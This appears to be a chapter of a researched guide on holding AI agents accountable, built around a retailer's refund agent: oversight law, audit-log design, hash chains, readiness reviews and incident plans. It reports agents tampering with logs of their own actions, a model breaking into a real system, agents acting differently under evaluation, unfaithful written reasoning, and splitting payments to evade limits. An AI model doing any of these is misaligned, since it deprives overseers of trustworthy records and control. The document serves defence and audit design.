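An employee can get a poor result without being lazy, for example because the retailer sends too many requests or leaves the return date off the screen. Blaming the employee for those problems would create a moral crumple zone. The retailer also should not pay bonuses for a high override rate, since employees could raise it by rejecting good requests.

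### What the law asks of overseers

Under the EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of trouble
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
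- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it. It does not require a person to approve every action, so a provider could rely partly on monitoring. But it sets no minimum for how many mistakes overseers must catch. Knowing about automation bias also does little to prevent it, since an employee who knows about it can still be tired after 200 requests.

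The rule is stricter for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two inattentive reviewers could still miss most errors. If each caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, together they would catch about 25%, or fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.

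Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that laws rely too much on human oversight. Green compared 41 policy documents, mostly laws and bills, with research on how people work with algorithms. Most of that research suggested that people could not reliably provide the oversight the policies required. Green concludes that the policies create a false sense of security, help governments justify using faulty algorithms, and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to junior staff.

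Green's main examples are officials who use algorithms to make decisions about people, such as judges who receive a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. Approving a refund proposed by an agent is a simpler task. Hossain and colleagues' results also suggest that people can oversee agents much better when they have better information, so poor oversight is not inevitable.

Under Green's proposal, a public agency could still rely on human oversight, but it would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. A retailer does not need public approval for its refund agent, but it can apply the same standard of evidence. If its approver catches only 10 of the 50 planted errors, the retailer should not treat that approver's review as a reason to let the agent propose larger refunds.

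## What records must an agent leave behind?

When the finance director asks about the £180 refund a month later, the employee who approved it may not remember it, and the agent's explanation is weak evidence. A reliable answer has to come from records the retailer's systems made at the time. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions these records must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict.

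### The five conditions

In their scheme, a verdict identifies the action, its context, whether it followed a stated rule, who was responsible and how well protected the evidence is. Each part of the verdict depends on one condition:

| Condition | The auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of the necessary details that survive for each |
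| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record shows; amount of activity in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Share of rules that the record can settle; delay before a violation becomes detectable |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the recovered chain |
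| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

A log can list nearly every action and still omit most of the details an auditor needs. Suppose that 2,000 refunds left the retailer's bank account last month and the agent's log lists 1,980 of them, so its coverage is 99%. For each refund, an auditor needs the order, the amount, the recipient, the reason and the result. If the log records only the order and the result, each entry has 40% of those details.

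The retailer needed the bank's records to calculate the 99%, because the agent's log does not show which actions are missing from it. Many actions, such as looking at a customer's file, do not appear in bank records. To check those, the retailer would have to compare the agent's log with the order system's, or run tests in which it knows what the agent did.

Lifecycle coverage means recording what happened around an action. In Nian and colleagues' example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether it was a routine message or an attempt to get around the check. At the retailer, an agent could get around a rejected refund by splitting it into smaller ones, and an auditor would not see this if the log omitted rejected requests.

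An unrecorded phase could be a single step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues measure the size of the gap as well as the share of phases that are missing. They leave open how to tell whether a log has no retries because none happened or because nobody recorded them. Marking the start and end of every phase would help.

An action counts as fully attributed only if the record preserves its whole delegation chain, from the tool back to the person who started it. That chain omits the manager who chose the £100 limit, so the retailer also needs a record of the settings in force and who approved them.

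Nian and colleagues consider a system auditable when it reaches chosen thresholds on the main measures, but they don't say where to set them, so a company could choose low thresholds and declare its agent auditable. High averages can also hide an important gap. The record might show whether the agent followed nine rules out of ten, but the tenth might be the rule about approving large payments.

### How one missing field makes a rule uncheckable

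The retailer has a rule that someone other than the requester must approve any refund above £100. Suppose that Sara, a customer service clerk, asks the agent to refund a customer £180. The log contains the amount, Sara's name and the word "approved", but no field for the approver. Two different histories fit this log:

- Her colleague Joe approved the refund, so the retailer followed its rule.
- Sara approved her own request, so she broke it.

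The log is identical in both cases, so any method that checks the rule from the log alone must give the same answer for both. "Followed" or "broken" will be wrong in one of them, so the only correct answer is "undecidable".

Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition. If *F* is the set of fields that a rule requires and *R* is the set that an auditor can recover from all the relevant records, the rule is decidable only if

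F ⊆ R

meaning that every field in *F* is also in *R*. Here *F* is {amount, requester, approver} and *R* is {amount, requester}. The approver is in *F* but not in *R*, so the rule is undecidable. They admit that this is not a deep result, since it follows almost directly from the definitions. But it means that recording more events does not help. A million entries without an approver field would still leave the rule uncheckable for every refund above £100.

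When a rule has a condition, the fields a record needs depend on the case as well as the rule. For an £80 refund, the amount alone shows that the retailer did not need an approval, so the missing approver's name does not matter.

The missing information may also be in another system. If the approval screen requires a login and only Joe logged in that afternoon, the login records identify him as the approver. But if no system recorded the approver, no later analysis of the records can supply the name.

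This reasoning applies only to rules that a program can check from recorded facts. Whether a coat was really faulty, or whether an email contained enough detail to identify a customer, usually requires judgement. The retailer can list the rules that a program can check, find the fields each one requires and confirm that some system records them.

### What to write down

Records of who approved an agent and how it was configured matter as much as records of what it did. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, which instructions and settings it had, and who approved its release. In many companies, these facts are scattered across configuration files, development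 tools and email threads.

One proposal is a single record that puts human decisions alongside technical events. An approval, for example, gets its own entry with the decision-maker's name, the reasons, the scope and any conditions. So does a waiver, which permits an exception to the usual controls. The proposal comes with a small open-source program meant to show that companies can add such a record to existing software with few changes.

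Nian and colleagues object that this record covers a model from training to deployment but not an agent's retries, tool calls and sub-agents. The retailer needs both kinds of record. The run log might show that the agent paid £180 without asking, while the settings history shows that an engineer changed the limit the day before.

An entry for the refund could look like this, with invented details:

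| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Number 7 in run 88213, at 14:02:11 |
| Requester | Sara Cole, through refund-agent-01 |
| Action | Pay £180 to the original card for order 5521 |
| Information used | Return date from the order system; returns policy, version 4 |
| Settings in force | Model version; instructions, version 12; £100 limit, last changed by Priya Nair |
| Rule applied | Above £100, someone other than the requester approves |
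| Approver | Joe Marsh, at 14:01:50, with a copy of the summary he saw |
| Result | Paid, with the bank's reference number |

The copy of the summary would show whether Joe could see the return date when he approved the refund.

The agent should not write these entries itself. The payment system can record the payment, and the approval screen can record Joe's decision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents in environments where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The risk is real, since OpenAI's agents tampered with the logs of their own actions during the Hugging Face incident.

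The retailer also cannot rely on rerunning the agent to find out what it did. According to the same guidance, an agent may act differently when given the same prompt, because the model's output is partly random and the agent's environment changes.

### Hash chains

Suppose the retailer now records approvers, and the log shows that Sara approved her own request. An administrator who wants to protect her could replace her name with Joe's, but a hash chain can reveal the change.

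A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The same data always produces the same hash, a tiny change produces a completely different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data that share a hash. In a chain, the hash of each event also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(e_i, h_(i-1))

Here *e_i* is event number *i*, *h_i* is its hash and *H* is the hash function. The first event has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value. Ojewale and colleagues' program uses the word "GENESIS" and a widely used function, SHA-256. For three events, the calculation is:

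- h_1 = H(e_1, GENESIS)
- h_2 = H(e_2, h_1)
- h_3 = H(e_3, h_2)

The table below shows invented, shortened hashes before and after the administrator changes the second event:

| Event | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sara requests a £180 refund | 4f1c | 4f1c |
| 2. Sara approves it (changed to "Joe approves it") | 9a07 | 71be |
| 3. The payment system pays £180 | c3d8 | 05e2 |

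If the administrator changes only the name, an auditor who recalculates the hashes gets 71be for the second event instead of the logged 9a07 and knows that something is wrong. If the administrator also replaces 9a07 with 71be, the second event passes the check but the third fails, because its hash, c3d8, was calculated from 9a07.

But the administrator can replace all the later hashes too. The hash function and the starting value are public, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can calculate 71be and 05e2 and store them. The new chain is consistent, and an auditor with nothing else to compare it against will accept it.

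Keeping the latest hash somewhere else prevents this. If the payment system sends c3d8 to the finance director before the administrator acts, the director can see that the rebuilt chain ends in 05e2 instead. A digital signature also works if the administrator does not have the signing key, because the administrator can calculate 05e2 but cannot produce a valid signature for it.

Deleting the end of the log is easier than changing the middle. If the administrator removes the third event, the first two still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has cut it short, but this is true only if the auditor knows what the last hash should be. Signing each entry does not help, because the remaining signatures are still valid. Someone other than the administrator has to hold the latest hash, or at least a count of the events.

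The outside copy also has to be recent. If the retailer sends the hash to the finance director each midnight, an administrator could still rewrite any entry logged since the previous midnight. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using outside timestamping services or, when several companies are involved, a ledger that a neutral party runs.

Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change entries without detection.
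- **Level 1:** nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them together.
- **Level 2:** a hash chain links the entries.
- **Level 3:** digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without trusting the system that produced them.

The ranking can mislead, because protection depends on who controls the log. A Level 1 append-only log held by an independent company may be safer than a Level 2 chain on a disk that the retailer's administrator can rewrite.

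None of these methods ensures that an entry is accurate. If the approval screen records Joe's name because Sara used his password, the chain will preserve the wrong name. Signing an old log proves only that nobody has changed it since it was signed, so the signature cannot rule out earlier changes.

### Is this practical?

Nian and colleagues support their case with three tools that members of their own group developed. They disclose this and call for independent replication.

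A code scanner found 617 possible security weaknesses in six well-known open-source agent projects and classed 269 as critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues infer that such projects are unlikely to meet the harder conditions for auditing. This is weak evidence, since a project could have insecure tools and excellent logs. Automated scans also raise many false alarms. A later version of the scanner reported 680 findings in OpenClaw, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as probably false.

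Their second tool, Aegis, provides more useful evidence. Aegis intercepts an agent's requests to use tools and checks each one against the company's rules. It then allows the request, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless requests. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of requests took no more than 23.1 milliseconds, whereas a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond.

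So the time needed to make good records doesn't justify skipping them. The other two results are less conclusive. A tool that missed one attack in 20 would still have about a 9% chance of blocking 48 in a row, and real attackers can adapt to whatever the tool checks. If the refund agent makes 12 tool requests for each of its 2,000 monthly refunds, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% means Aegis would wrongly flag about 288 requests a month, or nearly ten a day, which could contribute to approval fatigue.

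Aegis records which agent made a request, but not the full chain of people and agents behind it. Nian and colleagues have not yet measured all five conditions together on one working system.

### When the logs are missing

Companies sometimes have to investigate without a complete log. An agent's text may end up in a report or a support ticket with no record of which agent wrote it.

The third tool slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that someone who has the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each passage. In tests with groups of four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly. In a separate test that removed all the agents' identifiers, its score fell to between 22% and 24%. Competing methods scored about 4% at best, but even 24% is too low to justify blaming anyone.

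The method also works only if the keys are already in use when the agents write. It identifies authors of text, so it would not reveal who approved a £180 payment. It cannot check whether anyone broke a rule, and it cannot repair an altered log.

Ordinary records from other systems may be more helpful, as they were when PocketOS's customers had to rebuild their bookings. The retailer could recover the amount and time of each refund from its bank, but probably not the reason for it.

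### From what happened to what caused it

Even a perfect log shows only the order of events. Ojewale and colleagues accept that their audit trails cannot establish whether one event caused another, and they leave that judgement to people.

In a May 2026 proposal on provenance, Hu and colleagues set three broader requirements for records. The records must make it possible to measure how much each party contributed to a harm. They must let people trace responsibility to what happened and to what each party knew or should have known. The system must also produce them continuously, so that someone can intervene before the harm is irreversible.

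The requirement about knowledge makes evidence that never passed through the agent relevant, which the other schemes largely omit. Suppose the supplier warned the retailer in February that its model sometimes misreads return dates. That warning is evidence that the retailer could foresee the mistake. The retailer should keep such notices, along with test results and earlier complaints.

Hu and colleagues also tested monitors that use an agent's log to predict, during a run, whether the run will fail. On four sets of test tasks, the trained monitors did much better than chance. One version sorts behaviour into categories that people can read. On web-browsing tasks, it assigned a failure risk of 0.52 to repeated clicking without typing and 0.51 to searching for the wrong thing, often well before the run ended.

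These results suggest that a monitor could warn people in time to stop an agent, but predicting a failure doesn't identify who caused it. In Hu and colleagues' example, the monitor detected a badly chosen search, but they used their own judgement to attribute it to the developer of a search skill who had failed to set its boundaries.

Measuring a contribution would require an experiment. The retailer could set up a copy of the agent and give it the same complaint 100 times with the faulty limit and 100 times with the correct one. If the agent paid without approval in 90 of the runs with the faulty limit and in none with the correct one, the faulty limit's contribution would be about 0.9. The experiment works only if the retailer has kept the exact instructions, settings and data, and the supplier still offers the same version of the model.

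All this costs money, and Hu and colleagues consider the objection that such requirements would favour large companies and slow down useful products. They reply that the real obstacle to the adoption of agents is a lack of trust, and cite research on driverless cars. That may be true of agents that make payments or medical decisions, but it is a poor reason to demand the same records from an agent that books meeting rooms.

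### Too many records, in too many places

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' logs can become very large because they include long chains of reasoning and a lot of background material, much of it repetitive. If each of the refund agent's 12 steps per refund produces 160 kilobytes of text, 2,000 refunds a month produce less than four gigabytes, which is cheap to store but too much for anyone to read in full.

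The retailer can store repeated material, such as the returns policy, once and refer to it by its hash. It can also keep a short entry like the one above for every action and link each entry to the full text. Investigators would search the short entries first. A program could check them for broken rules, but only if they contain the fields the rules require.

Records that belong to other companies are harder to deal with. The retailer has the record of the approval, the payment company has the record of the transfer, and the supplier may have the only record of the model's inputs and outputs.

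Ojewale and colleagues propose a signed pointer as a solution. The supplier keeps its detailed log private but gives the retailer a signed note containing the log entry's location, the model version and a hash of the relevant material. In a dispute, an auditor can ask for the original and check it against the hash, so the supplier cannot substitute a more flattering version.

The retailer needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep the original and hand it over, because a pointer creates neither duty. A court may order disclosure, but only after a dispute has begun, and it cannot recover what the supplier has deleted. Nian and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of how several companies could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing all the evidence.

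### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI programs to other software. The protocol affects what companies can easily record, and its 28 July 2026 version changed this in several ways.

Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol could give a series of requests a shared session number, which auditors could use to work out which requests belonged together. The new draft version has no sessions, but it fixes the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One identifier can follow a request from the agent to the tool and on to any services behind it, if the software along the way supports it.

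Requests sent over the web must now also carry the name of the tool in a header, a label that network equipment can read without opening the request. A log of these headers alone would cover tool calls well but record little about each one. It would show that the agent used the refund tool, but not the amount or the order. Each request also names the program that sent it, but the record still needs the name of the person the program acts for.

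The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers are also phasing out the protocol's own logging feature, though they promise it will work for at least another twelve months. They recommend alternatives such as OpenTelemetry, a free set of tools for collecting logs and traces from many kinds of software.

Duraphe, a software engineer, argues in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, sees the removal of the logging feature as progress because it pushes companies towards proper infrastructure where they can search every request an agent makes to a tool. Duraphe's criticism is too strong on tracing, given the new identifier fields, but fair on logging. OpenTelemetry can store an approver's name, but only if someone has designed the approval system to send it.

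In their 2026 roadmap, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol named audit trails among the problems companies face, and they expected to solve most of these problems through optional extensions. A newer roadmap from August made agent identity one of its five priorities, according to WorkOS, which sells login software.

### The agent's written reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not be an accurate record of why they acted. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

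Models that reason at length before answering have also left out what influenced their answers. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but an auditor who has only the written reasoning cannot tell whether it is complete.

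The reasoning is still worth keeping as a source of leads. If the refund agent wrote that the coat came back within 30 days, the auditor can compare that with the return date in the order system. A mismatch would show that the stated reason was false, but not whether the agent misread the date or paid for some other reason. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatically checking whether agents do what they say they intend to do. Some providers give customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, which makes this evidence weaker still.

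### Privacy

Jenkins and colleagues describe how the records used to hold an agent to account can themselves become a form of surveillance. A medical agent that could seriously harm a patient has to be auditable, but its audit trail may contain the patient's most private information.

Data-protection law in the EU and the UK limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and forbids keeping it longer than that purpose requires. The test for missing fields can also help decide which data to keep. The retailer's approval rule requires the amount, the requester and the approver, but not the customer's account of a divorce that delayed the return. The retailer can justify keeping those three details for years and deleting the customer's message much sooner. But investigators sometimes need details that no rule mentioned, because nobody foresaw the incident.

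Deleting data can also break a hash chain, since removing the customer's message from an event changes the event's hash. The retailer can avoid this by storing the message separately and putting only a hash in the chain, calculated from the message and a long random number. As long as the retailer has both, an auditor can confirm that the message is genuine. If the retailer later deletes them, the chain remains valid. Without the random number, anyone who guessed short or predictable data, such as a customer's email address, could hash the guess and check for a match.

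Nian and colleagues consider such techniques promising but have not established which ones preserve enough detail for an audit. Jenkins and colleagues suggest judging each design by whether customers, regulators and courts can get the answers they are entitled to without seeing irrelevant personal data.

Employees have privacy interests too. A log of an employee's approvals also shows how fast they work and when they take breaks. Ojewale and colleagues warn that having logs should not become a reason to monitor staff, and they recommend also recording who looks at the logs.

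### Logging law and standards

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, detect substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires logs to include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Those identities are equivalent to the approver's name in the refund log. For most other systems, the Act does not list the fields. It does not explicitly require a high-risk recruitment agent's logs to identify who verified a result, so the deployer could meet the literal requirements of Article 12 and still be unable to establish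 who approved a rejection.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer may therefore have few logs to keep if the supplier runs the agent on its own computers. Providers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years, so they may still have the description of how a system should work more than nine years after the logs of what it did have been deleted.

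Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into a real system in January. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence. In England, a customer usually has six years to sue for breach of contract, so the retailer has good reason to keep its short payment and approval entries for that long.

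Technical standards may eventually supply the details that the Act leaves out. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging by AI systems, which European standards bodies have included in their programme of work for the AI Act. OpenTelemetry's contributors have been developing common names for recording agents, models and tool calls, which would make it easier to combine logs from different companies. But OpenTelemetry's conventions have treated a tool call's arguments and results as optional, partly because they may contain sensitive data, so a company could follow the conventions and still have no record of the £180.

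## What should be settled before an agent is deployed?

If no system recorded who approved the £180 refund, the retailer cannot recover the name afterwards. But it can still appoint an owner, write an incident plan or lower the payment limit the next morning. The case for deciding early is therefore much stronger for record-keeping than for these other matters, and an organisation does not have to settle all of them before deployment.

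### What cannot wait

The case for settling things before deployment is strongest for records. Hu and colleagues argue that engineers must design the necessary evidence into an agent, including how its models, tools and suppliers depend on one another, and cannot rely on reconstructing it from logs. Some documents can still be written late. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which describes how a company can audit its own AI systems, notes that an auditor can sometimes make engineers supply documents they never wrote. An engineer can draw a diagram of the payment system at any time, because the system is still there to inspect. But if nobody recorded why £100 was chosen in January, a finance director who asks in June must rely on the memory of someone who may now want to look careful.

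Limits and the authority to stop the agent must also be settled before deployment because, as IMDA and the Australian Signals Directorate both warn, agents can act faster than people can monitor them. Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay out £90 every 20 seconds, and the managers need two hours to meet and agree to stop it. Without a daily cap, the retailer would lose £32,400 in that time. With the £4,000 cap the managers had set months earlier, the agent would make 44 payments in about 15 minutes and then stop.

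Some responses come late even when there is time to act. OpenAI had weeks of warnings before the worst of the intrusion at Hugging Face, and its staff might have acted sooner if they had agreed beforehand which warnings required them to stop the evaluation.

People also judge a decision differently once they know how it turned out. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to perform a risky heart operation. The students rated the same decision as worse when the patient died. Similarly, a £4,000 cap that looked cautious in January may look reckless after a bad weekend.

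People are more likely to agree on a fair rule about who answers for a limit before launch, when nobody knows who will make the first mistake. After the limit has failed, they have something to lose, so Tom Ellis, the agent's owner, would prefer a rule that engineers are responsible, and Priya Nair, the payments engineer, would prefer a rule that owners are. Raji and colleagues cite surveys on tax in which companies were more willing to respect an audit that followed a fixed and tested method. Those surveys concern tax audits, but an engineer has similar reasons to distrust rules written after an accident.

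People can still be biased when they decide early. A team that wants to launch has a reason to play down the risks, and a senior manager can use the planning stage to pass responsibility to a junior one. The retailer can decide in advance only how it will investigate compensation and individual blame.

### Planning for an agent nobody can predict

The main objection to this planning is that nobody knows what the agent will do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners concede that complex models can behave in ways even their creators don't expect, so it is hard to assess the risks fully before deployment. They add that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Raji and colleagues acknowledge a similar criticism of risk-based governance, which failed to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis.

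The retailer can do much of the planning without predicting which fault will occur. It can cap daily payments, name an owner and record approvals. Other decisions depend on a forecast. Ellis accepted losses of £400 a month because tests suggested that one refund in 200 would be wrong. The actual rate could differ, because real customers may write stranger messages than the testers did.

A staged rollout lets the retailer check such forecasts while mistakes can do little harm. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced coding agents this way in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use them, and the agents were kept away from critical systems and could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. During this phase GovTech built central logging and a list of approved tool connections. The second phase, which was just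 beginning when IMDA described it, extends the agents to developers in other government agencies and then to contractors. GovTech also found during the first phase that its controls were tiring the people who had to approve actions, so it let agents run some commands in a sealed environment without approval. IMDA's account gives no error rates for either phase, so it is unclear how much harm the caution prevented.

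Each stage should last long enough that any mistakes are likely to appear. If one refund in 200 is wrong, a pilot of 200 refunds has about a 37% chance of containing no mistakes, so a clean result would prove little. With 600 refunds, that chance falls to about 5%. At 2,000 refunds a month, the retailer would need about nine days to process 600, plus the time to check each one by hand.

A pilot of that size is unlikely to reveal rare disasters. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 refunds has a 0.6% chance of appearing in the first 600. The retailer therefore still needs the daily cap after a successful pilot. It also needs a way to reduce the agent's access after widening it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using continuous evaluation to decide when to make either change.

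The retailer must repeat part of the review when something important changes. IMDA lists four kinds of trigger: technical changes such as a new model, changes in the business, signs of poor performance, and new legal requirements. A change of owner is not on the list but belongs there, because the new owner has not accepted the old one's risks. For the refund agent, the triggers might look like this:

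| Change | What the retailer repeats |
|---|---|
| New model or instructions | A fixed set of past refund cases, including difficult ones |
| New tool or connection | Tests of the new tool together with each existing one |
| Higher limit or wider permissions | Attempts to exceed the new limit, and a fresh decision to accept the risk |
| New owner | The owner's acceptance, and a practice stop with the new staff |
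| A jump in complaints, or a new consumer law | The original assessment of what could go wrong |

IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to the instructions. That is risky for an agent whose refunds can depend on a single word in them. A change can trigger a review only if someone notices it. A supplier may replace the model without telling its customers, so the retailer should ask for notice in the contract and run the fixed set of cases every week anyway.

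### The readiness review

A readiness review is a check before deployment that owners, limits, records and incident plans exist and work. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a detailed version for AI systems in general. They call it SMACTR, after its five stages. Applied to the refund agent, it would run as follows:

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the agent is for and whom it could harm, including customers whom it wrongly refuses. They barely touch the agent at this stage.
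2. Mapping: they find out who built each part and interview those people. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists how each part could fail and what would follow. One entry might be "return date missing, so the agent assumes the goods came back in time".
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that should already exist, such as a description of the model's limits, and note which are missing.
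4. Testing: they try to make the listed failures happen, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with what the company has promised, agree repairs with the engineers and advise whether to launch.

The auditors keep everything in a design history file, an idea from the medical-device industry. The file lets a later reader reconstruct the main decisions, such as why the retailer chose £100.

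Raji and colleagues illustrate the process with two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The auditors find that the system works less well for some groups, and the project can go ahead after changes such as more varied training data. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where a mistake could separate a family or leave a child in danger. The review may delay or cancel that project. The retailer's managers should also be willing to cancel a launch, because otherwise the review can only delay it.

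They also warn against yes-or-no checklists. A busy engineer will answer yes to "Is there a way to stop the agent?" The request "Describe how the person on call would stop it at 2 a.m." is harder to answer without thinking.

SMACTR relies on internal auditors, who Raji and colleagues admit share their employer's interests, and it doesn't specify what level of performance is good enough to launch. Raji and colleagues also wrote before companies deployed agents built on large language models, so their tests focus more on a model's outputs and fairness than on actions such as payments and deletions.

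Hu and colleagues' *Deployment Readiness Condition* is aimed at agents. A system is ready if and only if:

- its developers have documented how all its components depend on one another
- they have tested every combination of components that could be active together
- each party has set out its obligations, and the limits of its power to intervene, for the parties further down the chain
- people have practised the incident plan
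- the developers have checked with users that the process for obtaining informed consent works

The second requirement becomes impractical as tools are added. An agent with four tools has 15 possible combinations of one or more tools, which a team could test in an afternoon. With 20 tools there are 1,048,575, and testing them at one a minute would take about two years. A retailer whose supplier reveals little about its model cannot meet the first requirement either. Applied strictly, the requirements would rule out most commercial agents, and Hu and colleagues have not tried them on a working deployment. They are more useful as a list of questions and as another reason to give an agent few tools.

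IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, uses the right tools in the right order and handles errors. It also recommends examining every step as well as the result, and running each test several times. Google and Singaporean agencies used such step-by-step records when they tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance. The agent often included personal details the application did not need. Its written reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes treated everything it was given as required. This reasoning is weak evidence of the cause, but it gave the testers two possible faults to look for.

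In another of IMDA's cases, the consultancy Knovel tested whether an agent at the property company City Developments would reveal business data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. The testers logged in to restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions, which made the test much harder to pass than a single direct question would have. For instance, they used an account that covered only property to ask about a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

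### How much review each agent needs

Raji and colleagues do not explain how to choose which systems to audit. MSD, the drug company, has to make that choice for agents that serve 75,000 employees. According to IMDA, it sorts them into five levels of agency, based on factors such as what they may do, what data they use and how closely people oversee them. The level determines the review:

| Level of agency | Review at MSD |
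|---|---|
| Lower | A quick, lightweight process |
| Middle | The company's established AI impact assessment |
| Higher | Referral to specialists in the company's IT architecture, with testing where appropriate |
| Highest | Technical enforcement as well as monitoring |

MSD is building a checkpoint that applies company policy to agents with the highest levels of autonomy while they run, and it will not enable those levels until the checkpoint works. This order is sensible because a company that launched first would be relying on monitoring alone during the months when it knew least about the agent.

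Sorting agents this way saves effort, but it gives employees a reason to describe their agents as simpler than they are. Someone outside their team should therefore confirm the level. The level can also rise later. An agent that only recommends refunds might need only the quick process until an engineer connects it to the payment system.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC advised organisations in August to ask first how much autonomy, if any, the system needs. The retailer may find it easier to reduce the agent's level of autonomy than to review the agent properly.

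### Testing the controls

Somebody has to try to exceed the retailer's £100 limit to find out whether it works, because a review of documents can only confirm that the retailer intended to have one. In its advice on OpenClaw, the program behind the matplotlib agent, IMDA tells organisations to attempt forbidden actions before deployment.

A tester could ask the refund agent to pay £180 without approval. A refusal would show only that the model followed its instructions on that occasion. The tester should therefore also send the request straight to the payment system, using the agent's key. Useful attempts include £180, £100.01 and two payments of £90 for the same order, all to a test account. This also works for agents that behave differently under evaluation, because the payment system applies the same limit whether or not anyone is testing it.

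The second test is to stop the agent. The person on call should do it, preferably on a Sunday evening, while someone times it. Engineering, security and finance should each try to stop the agent using only their own switch. The testers then check what happened to half-finished refunds and whether any system still accepts the cancelled key. That last check would expose an agent that relies on permissions it verified only at start-up.

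For the third test, an internal auditor picks a past refund at random and explains it from the records alone. The auditor has to establish who asked for the refund, which rule applied, who approved it and what that person saw. If the auditor has to ask Nair which limit was in force, the records fail the test, even if Nair remembers correctly. Before launch, the auditor can use a refund from the pilot.

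Each test can fail even when no one has been careless. Discovering a missing field during an audit costs much less than discovering it during a legal dispute with a customer.

### The incident plan

The person who leads the response needs to know the agent well and act quickly. At the retailer, Ellis or his deputy could lead the response to wrong refunds, and the head of security could lead if someone steals the agent's key. The finance director is still accountable for the review afterwards.

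The people who can stop the agent also need to know when to do so. IMDA recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each kind of alert. Some alerts can wait for a scheduled check, others should pause the agent until a person has reviewed the problem, and the most serious should shut it down and start a fallback. The retailer might decide that three undeserved refunds in a day require a call to Ellis and that ten require an immediate stop.

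The first hours could go as follows:

1. Whoever notices the problem and has stop authority halts the agent and blocks its payments, but does not delete the machine it runs on.
2. Security copies the logs, instructions, settings and any notes the agent has stored to a place that neither the agent nor its usual administrators can change.
3. Security cancels the agent's key and keeps a record of the key's identifier and permissions, so that investigators can match it to log entries in other systems.
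4. Legal asks the supplier and the payment company to preserve their own records, using a request it has already drafted.
5. Customer service identifies the people affected from the payment records and tells them what happened.
6. Legal works out which regulators to notify and by when.

Engineers should let security finish making copies before they correct the agent's instructions. They will want to make the correction first because it might fix the problem, but it may also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. When they make repairs, they need an earlier version to return to. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government bodies to be able to restore the last known safe state.

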